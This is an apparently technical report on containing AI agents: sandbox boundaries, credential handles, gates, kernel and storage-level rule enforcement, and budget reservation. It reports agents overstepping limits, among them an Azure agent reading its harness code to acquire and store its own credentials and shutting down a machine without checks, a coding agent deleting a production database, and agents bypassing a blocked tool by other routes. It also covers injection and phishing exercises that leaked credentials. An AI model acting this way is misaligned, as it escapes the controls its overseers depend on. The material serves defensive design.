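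A rule that checks only the destination must allow or block all requests to the same place. Anthropic's address provides both model answers and file storage to anyone with a key, so a rule that allowed Claude to reach its model also allowed it to store files in a stranger's account. Anthropic now thinks of its list of allowed addresses as granting capabilities, with every function at those addresses open to attack.

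Wang and Zheng argue similarly, and their rules cover the type of request and the exact path as well as the address. For encrypted traffic, this requires the sandboxed programs to trust a proxy that can decrypt what they send. Even those rules might not have stopped the leak, because uploads to the user's account and to the attacker's account differ only in the key. Anthropic's fix checks the key with a new proxy in the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token. The proxy has to be in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

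The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Prasakis's sandbox has a switch that cuts off the network but leaves api.anthropic.com reachable so that Claude can keep working. That exemption is safe only if something checks whose account each request uses. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the shared package service was a permitted destination that could do more than supply packages. If the clean-up agent can reach the company's archive provider and nothing checks which account it uses, it can upload the company's files to any other customer's account with that provider.

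### Credentials the agent can use but not hold

During an early test, the Azure SRE Agent was submitting a change to a code repository when its short-lived GitHub token expired. The harness was supposed to supply credentials, but its source code was on a filesystem the agent could read. The agent worked out from that code how to request a new login, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens for later. No attacker was involved. The environment had given the agent access to the software that governed it and allowed it to acquire and store its own credentials.

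A list of permitted addresses would not have helped much. As Microsoft observes, the places where someone could use a stolen token are often the places the agent needs to reach anyway. Microsoft decided instead that the sandbox should be able to use credentials without possessing them. When the agent runs Git (the standard program for managing versions of code) to send a change to GitHub, the process now works like this:

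1. Git looks for a credential in its usual way, so nobody has to rewrite it.
2. It receives a handle, a meaningless string that works only at the outgoing proxy.
3. Git includes the handle in its request to GitHub, and the request goes to the proxy, which is outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy checks that the tool call behind the handle is still active, that the request is going to the approved repository, that it performs the approved operation, and that the handle is unused.
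5. If everything matches, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.
6. The handle expires when the request is complete, so sending it again achieves nothing.

If a script in the sandbox copies the handle and tries to use it on a different repository, the proxy rejects the request at step 4. The real credential never appears in the sandbox's files or memory, in the logs, or in the model's context.

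The product documentation is less consistent. Microsoft's *Security Overview* says that the proxy inserts the token and the tool's code never handles it. Another Microsoft page says the same but also describes a separate identity service that issues a short-lived token to the tool's process inside the sandbox. The difference matters because other code in the sandbox might be able to copy a token that enters it even briefly. The second page also gives some tokens a lifetime of about an hour, so not all tokens are single-use.

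OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, also inserts credentials at the network boundary, according to Red Hat. Cloudflare notes that a company can also write narrower permissions into its own proxy when an outside service offers only broad ones. For example, if the clean-up agent's storage provider issues only keys that can delete anything, the proxy could still restrict each request to one file. Cloudflare also warns that intercepting all of a sandbox's traffic efficiently is hard.

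Handles protect only the credentials that the platform supplies. The customer's password that the Azure agent memorised entered the sandbox as ordinary text, and after the model read it, the password spread to other agents working on the same problem. The system had no filter between the tool's output and the model. Microsoft is piloting one, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises, so a password in an odd format in a spreadsheet might still get through.

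A handle also doesn't make the action correct. The Azure agent had legitimate authority to shut down the machine, but it did so without finishing its safety checks.

### Moving the harness out of reach

The expired token and the screenshot both caused trouble because, in the first version of the Azure agent, Microsoft had put the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote on one machine. It had copied this arrangement from coding assistants, whose users are usually watching. Adding more checks to the harness would not have solved the problem, because the agent could have read, changed or disabled them.

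Microsoft now runs the harness in its own trusted environment and the model's code and tools in a separate microVM for each agent. The harness and the microVM communicate only through a narrow set of structured requests. Inside the microVM, the agent can examine files and start programs freely, but it cannot reach the software that supplies its tools, applies its rules or manages its credentials. According to Microsoft's documentation, each tool call also starts a new process, and everything that process started ends with the call, so one call cannot see another's settings.

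The boundary can also go elsewhere. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running agents, studied more than 20 sandboxing products and found that some enclose the whole agent, some only its tools and code, and some only the code it generates. It recommends enclosing the whole agent on a developer's laptop, where the main worry is the real credentials stored on the machine. For production systems with many customers, it recommends keeping the harness outside the sandbox, as Microsoft does. Enclosing only generated code leaves the agent exposed with full access to credentials, and Red Hat regards that as a starting point for teams that already have agents running.

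Putting the whole agent in a sandbox protects the laptop, but the agent may then be able to tamper with its harness. A company that does this needs to keep important controls, such as the outgoing proxy, outside the sandbox.

### Three products, three boundaries

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of its main agent products, depending on where the agent runs and whether its user can judge what it is doing. (Such detailed accounts are unusual. Willison (2026), who praised this one, often complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly.)

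Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, inside a gVisor container on the company's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. This prevents the agent from damaging the user's computer, but also from working on the files there. Most of the preparation went into protecting Anthropic's own systems and isolating customers from one another.

Claude Code needs access to a developer's own machine to be useful, and a virtual machine would slow it down. It uses a process sandbox that lets the agent read files and write in its working folder but denies network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests to the user by 84%. However, a separate process decides whether to sandbox each command, so persuasive text or a tired user can cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

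The phishing exercise also used Claude Code, which sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default, so it would have had to block the outgoing request to stop the leak.

The exercise also showed that text can remain dangerous after a test ends. Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, before someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

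Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom could not tell whether a command was safe to approve. Anthropic therefore put it in a full virtual machine, which can reach only its settings and the folder the user has chosen. Credentials stay in the host computer's password store. At first the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to grant exceptions. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the harness out and kept the code inside. It judges the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network.

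Anthropic and Microsoft chose similar arrangements, but Microsoft wanted to protect its harness, while Anthropic mainly wanted its product to keep responding when something broke. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts those servers, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

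Anthropic had not expected that isolating Cowork so strongly in a virtual machine would also block monitoring by the software that companies use to detect attacks on their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they cannot watch the agent live.

### Why the custom parts failed

In the Cowork leak, the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed, while the standard isolation software held. Anthropic says this is because skilled attackers have been testing the standard components since long before agents existed, and the components' developers have had time to fix the flaws those attackers found.

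That is probably true, but it doesn't fully explain this leak. The proxy correctly checked each destination against its list, but the rule itself was wrong, so a proxy with 20 years of testing behind it would have let the same files through. Standard components are also easier to get right in one respect, because keeping code away from the host's kernel means much the same thing for every customer. The proxy's rule had to match what Anthropic wanted this product to do, and nobody else could have tested that in advance.

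Companies can't avoid custom parts entirely. Anthropic's fix for its custom proxy was another custom proxy, and Microsoft's handles depend on a proxy that has to identify which tool call is active, which repository it may use and what it may do there. A mistake about any of these would release a real credential. The company with the clean-up agent can run the agent's code in a standard sandbox and keep its own proxy small enough to read in full. It should also test requests that ought to fail, such as an upload to the right archive provider with the wrong customer's key.

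## Where should the rules be enforced?

Suppose the company also forbids the clean-up agent to delete any file under legal hold, an order to keep a file because a court case may need it. Held files can be anywhere on the shared drive, and the legal department adds and lifts holds every week, so a key that excludes one folder can't enforce the rule. Something has to compare each file with the department's register of current holds, and the company could put that check in five places.

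| Place | Information available there | What a check there misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text in the context | Any hold that the text does not mention | Anyone whose text reaches the model |
| Harness | The proposed call and the conversation | What a script does once it is running | Whoever maintains the harness, and the agent if it can write to the harness's files |
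| Gate at the delete tool | The call and the current register | Deletions through any other tool | The tool's provider, and anyone who can edit the register |
| Operating system | Every file that the agent's programs open, change or delete on that machine | Deletions inside a remote service | The machine's administrators |
| Storage service | Every request to change a stored file, from any program | The conversation, and copies of the file elsewhere | The service's administrators, and anyone whose key can lift holds |

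### Why the prompt is not enough

The easiest option is to write the rules in the prompt, which can express any rule that can be put into words. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model may or may not comply. One of her examples is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

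The rule can also drop out of the model's context during a long run. But even a model that has the rule in its context and always obeys it could delete a file on hold, because neither the rule nor a filename like "budget-2019.xlsx" shows whether that file is on hold.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested this kind of failure on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In half of its 120 office tasks, the user's request would break a company policy for a reason that appeared nowhere in the agent's context. For example, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one innocuously named file in it is a headcount-planning document that only HR and management may see. In other tasks, the user asks the agent to delete an email thread that is part of an ongoing legal matter.

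The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky tasks. They had been prompted to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the number of violations. But a more cautious model would still have had to guess which file was the problem.

Wu and Gong then added a few sentences to the prompt stating the company's general rules, but not which files or people they applied to. Violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky tasks, presumably because a model given the rules can decline or hedge when a request sounds risky. The improvement varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the policy in 25% of risky tasks and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

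Wu and Gong built a checker called Sentinel to find out how much the missing facts mattered. Sentinel has its own map of the company's people, documents and projects, including details that the agent never receives, such as who may read a document. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a temporary copy of the map and tests whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. One condition requires a user's confirmation before the agent deletes anything marked as highly important.

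Sentinel classified 93.0% of the recorded runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a simpler checker that searched the visible text for words such as "salary" and "breach". Sentinel's map was complete because the researchers had built both the map and the tasks, and no real company's records are that complete. Even with this map, Sentinel failed to block 37 of the 304 violations, mostly because its conditions didn't cover every case.

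The company could paste its register of holds into the prompt, but the copy would be out of date as soon as the legal department changed the original. If the company gave the agent a tool for looking up holds, it would still be relying on the model to use the tool before every deletion and act correctly on the answer.

### Checking the tool call

The simplest check in the harness compares each tool call with a pattern. For example, it could block the deletion of any path that contains the word "legal". That rule would let the agent delete the held budget.

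A gate at the delete tool can do better because it looks up the file in the register at the moment of deletion. It is a small function:

gate(tool, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

If the gate rejects the call, the deletion never runs, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. It can then leave the file alone and continue.

Three research groups have tested checks outside the prompt on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The agent's prompt contains the company's policy, but some of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses four hand-written gates. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses software to turn a written policy into gates. In *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a second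 model reads the policy and the conversation before each change and decides whether to allow it.

| Study | Agent's model | Measure | Policy in prompt only | With the added check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Airline tasks completed | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Airline tasks completed | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | Airline changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% |
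| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | Retail changes that broke a rule | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Airline tasks completed in all four attempts | 46% | 58% |
| Kang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Airline tasks completed in all four attempts | 72% | 78% |
| Kang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Airline tasks completed in all four attempts | 48% | 60% |

Blocking forbidden actions helps an agent finish more tasks. Reddy and colleagues explain that a forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, so the task has failed even though the agent reports success. In their tests with GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures were of this kind, with no error message from any tool.

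Almost all of the improvement came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls, and every block was correct. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without it, because the gate checked the booking rather than the customer's story. A block doesn't always lead to a good outcome, though. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five attempts.

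The GPT-4o mini result held up when the researchers repeated it with 15 new attempts per task. They have not repeated the GPT-5.2 result, and its margin of error runs from almost no improvement to about 21 percentage points. They also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gates might do less well on new tasks.

Yu and colleagues report a much larger reduction for the airline, but the 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. A more lenient reading gives 36.8%. The agent also made far fewer changes with the gates in place (116 instead of 353), so it avoided some violations by doing less. However, it completed more tasks consistently, so it was not just giving up. In retail, the number of changes fell only slightly, from 611 to 582, and violations still fell by more than three-quarters.

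These gates take facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements. This restriction would be particularly useful for the clean-up agent. If the agent writes that the legal department has released a file, the gate ignores that statement.

### The same deletion by another route

A gate at the delete tool applies only to the delete tool. The clean-up agent could destroy a held file in several other ways:

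- It could run a command that removes the file.
- It could save an empty file under the same name.
- It could start a script that tidies the whole folder.
- It could use another MCP tool that also has delete access.
- It could move the file to a temporary folder and then delete it there. If the register lists files by location, the gate looks up the new location and finds no hold.

If a rule blocks a tool by name, an agent can still cause the effect the rule was meant to prevent by using a different name. An agent may do this without any malicious intent, because after a refusal it may try something else to complete its task.

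The operating system is a better place to catch this, because commands, scripts and local tools all have to ask it to change a file. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe a system that puts the check inside the Linux kernel. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, an administrator loads rules that the agent cannot weaken. The agent may later add stricter rules for itself.
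2. The kernel attaches a label to the agent's process, and every program that process starts inherits the label. Labels also pass to the files a program writes and to the programs that later read them.
3. When a labelled program tries to delete a file, start another program or connect to the network, the kernel compares the attempt with the rules.
4. Depending on the rule, it blocks the attempt, stops the program or only sends a warning. The agent receives an explanation, such as "run the tests before committing".

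The labels let the kernel enforce rules about sequences of actions, which a check on a single call cannot do. For example, a rule can forbid the agent from saving a new version of a program unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects. For each rule, an agent produced two sessions that obeyed it and three that broke it: one directly through a tool, one through a script and one inside a file that looked harmless to run. This gave 114 sessions with a violation and 76 without. The researchers replayed each session to a test agent, let the agent continue for a few steps, and had a model judge the outcome.

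| Check | Violations put right (of 114) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| Tracking of data between tool calls (FIDES) | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three checks on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations. The difference came mainly from the scripts and disguised files, which the researchers chose to make two-thirds of the violations. ActPlane's advantage would be smaller where agents rarely use scripts.

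False alarms are a real drawback of ActPlane, which wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, or nearly one in four, although the other three checks did worse. The researchers attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. The version without explanations used the same kernel engine and had only one false alarm, so the explanations seem to have often pulled the agent away from work it was allowed to do. But a bare "permission denied" gives an agent no guidance on what to do next, and without explanations the agent corrected itself after only 31.4% of detections, compared with 97.7% with them.

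After the researchers revised the rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure comes from the same sessions that guided the revision, so it is not an independent test. The extra work slowed a replay of typical agent activity by 1.9%.

The kernel can't observe what happens inside another computer. In a second test, on 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe actions that an unprotected agent had completed. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The actions it missed included uploads and database changes inside a separate service that the kernel could not observe. If the company's shared drive is a cloud service, the clean-up agent's machine only sends encrypted requests to the provider, so a request to list files looks much the same from the kernel as a request to delete one.

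A kernel rule can also be too specific. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about the standard Git program doesn't apply to a custom program that does the same job. The kernel rule for the clean-up agent should therefore forbid deleting the file, whichever program attempts it.

### Enforcing the rule in the storage service

All access to files on a shared drive goes through the storage service. If the service records a hold, which forbids deleting a file, as a property of the file itself, the hold remains when the file is moved. The service can then refuse a deletion request whether it comes from the delete tool, a script or another agent. It would also have to refuse requests to overwrite the file or make it expire early, since those destroy it too.

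This option has less experimental evidence than the others. The closest evidence comes from the shop in τ²-bench, whose tools already refuse many forbidden changes. When Reddy and colleagues added gates there, the agent completed 37 of 64 attempts instead of 40, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop came largely from a mistake in one gate, which blocked corrected requests that the shop's own tool would have accepted. Repeating a rule that the service already enforces therefore adds little and can introduce new errors.

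Even so, Yu and colleagues found that 30.8% of an unprotected agent's changes in the same shop broke a rule. The two results are compatible because the shop's tools can check whether an order is still open, but probably not whether the customer agreed to the change. Similarly, the storage service can enforce a hold because it stores the hold, but it has no record of what the manager told the agent.

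The service's protection also depends on who can lift a hold. The keys held by the clean-up agent and any agent it can ask for help should let them delete ordinary files but not change holds. Copies outside the service, such as one on an employee's laptop, need a separate rule.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Ordinary code can enforce the hold rule because a file is either on the register or it isn't. Other rules are harder to code. Suppose the manager also tells the agent to delete a file only if its owner agrees, and an owner replies, "Fine by me, but leave the tender documents until Anna is back." A program that searches for "fine" would delete the tender documents too, and one that accepts only "yes" would keep even the files the owner agreed to delete.

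Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline's policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. They also prove that a check cannot handle such requirements well if it sees only the proposed call. Let A be the call, H everything that happened before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call obeys the policy given both. If the check gives a probability as its answer, and we score it by the average squared error, then ignoring H adds at least this much error:

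extra error = E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

This is how much the right answer varies between histories that end in the same call, averaged over all calls. Suppose the owner agreed beforehand to half of the requests to delete a certain file, but not to the rest. The right answer is then equally likely to be 1 or 0, so its variance is 0.25. A check that has to answer yes or no will be wrong half the time whichever answer it gives, and a more sophisticated check would do no better without more information.

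Their experiment is consistent with this. When they removed the conversation from the second model's input, the model approved none of the changes in 104 runs where the customer's request was legitimate.

They also compared their system with ToolGuard, which uses fixed code to check the arguments of each call. ToolGuard raised the share of tasks completed in all four attempts from 46% to 52% with GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 72% to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. ToolGuard blocked too much legitimate work. With GPT-5.4, it stopped 74% of attempted changes, while the second model stopped 44% but caught more violations.

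Fixed gates did help in Reddy and colleagues' study, but most of the benefit came from one gate, which enforced a rule that could be checked against the database. ToolGuard tried to cover much more of the policy. The proof shows that the check needs the relevant history. Code can use that history if someone records it in a form that code can read, so the proof doesn't favour models over code. For example, if owners agreed by ticking a box, the company wouldn't need a model to interpret their replies.

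Relying on a model's judgement to enforce the rules also has problems. The gains were only about one percentage point for the shop and the telecoms company, and several of the airline results for individual models were within the margin of error. When the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved a request, the system refused 21 of the 24 forbidden tasks in all four attempts, down from all 24. The false claim would not affect a gate that checks the booking.

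Models are also slower and less consistent. Yu and colleagues built their own version of the second-model check, which made runs 74% longer on average, while their gates took microseconds. Zheng and colleagues repeated their comparison with a different model and measured how often each system got the same result. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, pattern matching scored 0.92 and the model that judged tool calls scored 0.59. A company that changes its judging model may therefore get different decisions under the same written policy.

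The choice between logic rules, a hand-written program and a model may matter less when the facts are already structured. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gave all three the same structured facts, and each decided all 20 cases correctly. Some cases involved two actions that looked harmless but were dangerous together, such as reading private data and then using the network. Ravindran and Deochake designed the cases alongside the rules, so the perfect scores show mainly that each version implemented the rules properly.

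The harder test was deciding which of 16 tools to admit. With the fullest evidence, the hand-written program rejected all eight malicious tools but also five of the eight harmless ones. The logic rules and the model each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. Fixed code gives the same answer every time, but in this test it was often too strict.

The company can use both kinds of check, as long as the model cannot overrule the code. If the register shows a hold, the code blocks the deletion. If there is no hold but the model doubts that the owner agreed, the model can refer the deletion to a person. This way, an attacker who persuades the model still cannot get a held file deleted.

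Keeping the judging model separate from the acting one probably also helps. When Kang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to review its own proposed changes, its success rate rose from 46% to 50%. It rose to 58% when a separate instance of the same model did the review. Baracaldo goes further and advises against using the same model as its own guard, because the same trick can work on both copies.

### When the written rule is wrong

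One objection to enforcing rules in code is that people, or the models that help them, will write the rules badly. Code applies a bad rule exactly as written, whereas a model might detect that the rule makes no sense.

When Yu and colleagues had a model turn the airline's policy into rules, 36.7% of the first drafts had structural defects. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

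People also write bad rules. One of the four gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote by hand was meant to stop incorrect baggage charges, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked should have been allowed.

Software can find many of these defects before a rule takes effect. Yu and colleagues use simple checks to determine whether a rule blocks the only tool that could satisfy it, whether the tool accepts the argument that the rule reads, and whether the rule can ever be true. For the clean-up agent, these checks would catch a rule that required it to consult the register before using any tool but also blocked the tool for doing so.

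Some rules are well formed but still block the wrong things. To find these, Yu and colleagues replay each rule over recordings of an unprotected agent and count how often it would have stopped work that turned out well. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool in successful runs. The company could replay its hold rule over last month's clean-ups. It should also test the rule on files that ought to be protected, including a renamed file and one that went on hold five minutes ago.

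Neither method will detect a missing rule. In a separate test with a simulated bank, the gates made by Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to people the user had named or had paid before. Injected instructions never got money to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs they got the agent to pay the wrong person among those the user had paid before. The gates allowed these payments because the policy permitted them.

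There are also rules that code cannot enforce. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects. About 17% concerned things like the agent's reasoning or tone, which leave no trace that a program could check. Nearly three-quarters of the rest relied on knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, the kernel cannot enforce "Run the full test suite" until someone specifies the command.

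The usual answer is to enforce the rules in several layers, so that one can catch what another misses. This works only if the layers fail in different ways. Baracaldo warns that a better-trained model with a carefully written prompt is still a single layer, because both depend on the same model behaving well. A gate and a storage service add protection if each checks for legal holds independently, but neither will stop the deletion of a file that the legal department forgot to register.

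Rules at different layers can also conflict. A customer may have a legal right to have a file erased while a court case requires the company to keep it. Older access-control systems settle such conflicts with explicit rules about which policy takes precedence. Some hospitals' systems, for example, let an emergency doctor open a patient's record even if the normal rules forbid it. According to Baracaldo, conflicts between rules written in plain language remain an open problem, so the company should decide in advance whether the agent must keep the file or stop and ask.

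### How to place a rule

To decide where a rule belongs, the company can work through four steps:

1. **Describe the effect to prevent, not the tool.** "No file on the register may disappear or change" covers scripts and overwriting. "Do not call the delete tool on a held file" does not.
2. **Find the facts that settle the question.** The register settles whether a file is on hold. Only the correspondence settles whether an owner agreed.
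3. **List the routes to the effect and find where they meet.** On a single machine, this is usually the operating system. For files in a shared service, it is the service.
4. **Ask who can change the check, the rule and the facts.** The agent should not be able to change any of them, and neither should anyone whose text the agent reads.

By these steps, the storage service should enforce the hold rule. It has the necessary information if the legal department records each hold there, all the routes pass through it, and the agent's key cannot lift a hold. A gate at the delete tool is still useful if it reads the same record, because it can return an explanation of the refusal that the agent understands. Telling the agent in the prompt to skip held files saves time but does not reliably protect them.

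The rule about owners' agreement is harder to enforce, because the evidence of agreement is in the correspondence, while all the ways to delete a file go through the storage service. A judge in the harness can read the correspondence, but a script could bypass the judge. The company can solve this by having the judge, or a person in doubtful cases, record each owner's agreement next to the file, and having the service refuse to delete any file without that record. The clean-up agent must not be able to write the record itself.

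## How can limits on steps, time and money be made to hold?

The storage service can refuse every forbidden deletion and still let the clean-up agent make permitted calls all weekend. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system asked each other for clarification for eleven days. The team found out when it received a bill for $47,000. The system had no spending limit, no stopping condition and no live record of its costs.

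### What can be limited

| Limit on | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | An endless loop | A few very expensive calls |
| Tool calls | Repeated searches or emails | One call that returns an enormous file |
| Tokens | Long contexts and long answers | Charges for paid tools |
| Money | A large total bill | Harmful actions that cost almost nothing |
| Elapsed time | A run that hangs | Many fast calls made in parallel |
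| Processor time and memory | A script that overloads the machine | Work on other companies' machines |
| Number of sub-agents | One request that turns into hundreds | A single expensive sub-agent |

Most of these limits apply to running totals, but memory use and the number of active sub-agents can fall again, so software limits their peak. Ye and Tan end a run as soon as it reaches any one limit. Their measure of how close a run is to that point is the highest percentage used of any allowance. If the clean-up agent has used 30% of its time, 50% of its calls and 90% of its money, its run is at 90%.

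Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, and all of them could limit steps and time. A step limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit, though, because the harness sends the whole context to the model at every step and the provider charges for it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls as:

total input = N × P + (N(N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

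P is the size of the first prompt and T is the amount each tool result adds. If the clean-up agent starts with 5,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000, 40 calls use 980,000 input tokens and 80 calls use 3.56 million, so doubling the calls multiplies the input by more than three and a half. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill but don't remove the growth.

### Why a stated limit or a late check fails

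Telling the agent in its prompt to spend no more than $10 is steering. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in the prompt.

Software that adds up the cost after each call is more reliable, but it can only stop the next call. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, ran a looping task with a two-cent cap on five common set-ups, three that limited steps or turns and two that tracked spending after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the runs were nearly identical and amount to about one observation per set-up. In another test, with step limits and a cap of about half a cent, spending on one provider's model exceeded ten times the cap.

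Exceeding a limit by one call may be tolerable if calls are cheap. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, a late check on a $0.10 limit let spending reach at most $0.105. The overshoot is much larger when several agents share a budget.

Suppose the clean-up agent has spent $9.50 of its $10 budget and starts ten sub-agents, one for each remaining folder. Each sub-agent is about to make a call that costs $0.40. Each checks the budget before any of the others has paid, correctly finds $0.50 left, and goes ahead. The ten calls cost $4.00, which brings total spending to $13.50.

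### Reserve, run, settle

The way to prevent this is to take the money out of the budget before the call:

1. **Estimate the most the call could cost.** For a model call, this is the price of the full input plus the price of the longest answer the harness will allow.
2. **Check and reserve in one indivisible step.** If the available budget covers the estimate, set that amount aside. Otherwise, refuse the call.
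3. **Make the call.**
4. **Settle.** Record the actual cost and return the rest of the reservation.

The available budget is:

available = limit − settled spending − outstanding reservations

In the example, the first sub-agent reserves $0.40, which leaves $0.10. The software refuses the other nine calls, and spending stops at $9.90. Step 2 has to be indivisible because otherwise two sub-agents could both check before either had reserved, and the race would return.

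Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents and a cap of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23. When the sub-agents only checked the budget, all three went ahead and together spent 69 in all 30 trials. With a lock that let only one sub-agent check and reserve at a time, one call ran and the other two were refused, so spending stopped at 23. Each call had to reserve 31, and two reservations would have exceeded the cap. A second call could have run if it had waited for the first to return its unused 8.

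The main drawback of this method is that it reserves more money than it spends. Khan's default estimator reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. In a trial on a working agent framework with a cap of $0.05, the software allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest after spending $0.0404. The remaining money would have paid for about five more tasks at their average cost, but it was less than the worst-case estimate for one. Asking the provider for an exact token count brings the estimate close to the actual cost, but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

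The estimate must also be a true maximum. Providers of some reasoning models charge for hidden text that the limit on answer length does not cover, so Khan's guarantee does not apply to those models. For them, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's controls over reasoning. The method also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly and not changing its prices during a run.

This works only if every paid call goes through the same ledger. If a script in the sandbox holds its own key to the model provider, it can spend money that the ledger never records. If a provider offers a spending cap on its own servers, the company should set that too, because nothing in the sandbox can bypass it. But the cap covers only spending at that provider, and it may not be able to divide a budget among agents.

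### When nobody knows what a call cost

If the connection drops just after the harness sends a request, the provider may have done the work and charged for it, or it may never have received the request. If the provider did charge and the harness returns the reserved money to the agent's budget, the agent can spend the same money twice.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that releases the budget reserved for a call if it can establish that the call never started. If it knows what the call used, it charges that amount. If the call may have started and the runtime has no better measurement of what it used, it charges the full reservation. A timeout does not count as evidence that the call never started.

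*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the reservation pending until the system can establish the outcome, and forbids blindly repeating the call. Either rule stops the agent from spending the reserved money elsewhere. Charging the maximum lets the accounts close, but it can waste budget on a call that never ran. Leaving the reservation pending allows a more accurate charge later, but it may delay the run.

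### Budgets for sub-agents

If each sub-agent started with a fresh $10, an agent near its limit could get more money by starting another one. Ye and Tan therefore require the budgets an agent hands out to fit within its own:

parent's own spending + budgets given to sub-agents ≤ parent's budget

They report no violations of this rule in their tests. Agent libOS enforces a similar rule by charging each use to the agent that made it and to every agent above it. If the clean-up agent gives a sub-agent $1 and that sub-agent starts three helpers, the helpers' calls count against both the $1 and the original $10.

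Giving each sub-agent its own share in advance prevents the race, because no two sub-agents draw on the same money. But it can leave every share too small to use. When Khan divided the cap of 60 into three shares of 20, no sub-agent could reserve 31, so none ran. With a cap of 100, each share was 33, so all three ran, and they spent 69 in total. A shared budget wastes less, but it is safe only if every programmer remembers to use the lock.

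Khan's software is written in Rust, a programming language that can prevent two parts of a program from owning the same value. A program that tries to spend the same budget twice does not compile, so a programmer who forgets to lock the budget finds out before the program runs. A correct lock limits spending at least as well, and for a single agent a four-line counter in Python worked equally well.

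### What 63 overruns had in common

Khan also compiled a catalogue of budget overruns from 2023 to 2026 by searching the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110: 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers had acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

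| Main cause | Cases (of 110) |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No way to set a budget | 12 |
| Sub-agents that multiplied the calls | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflated the cost | 6 |

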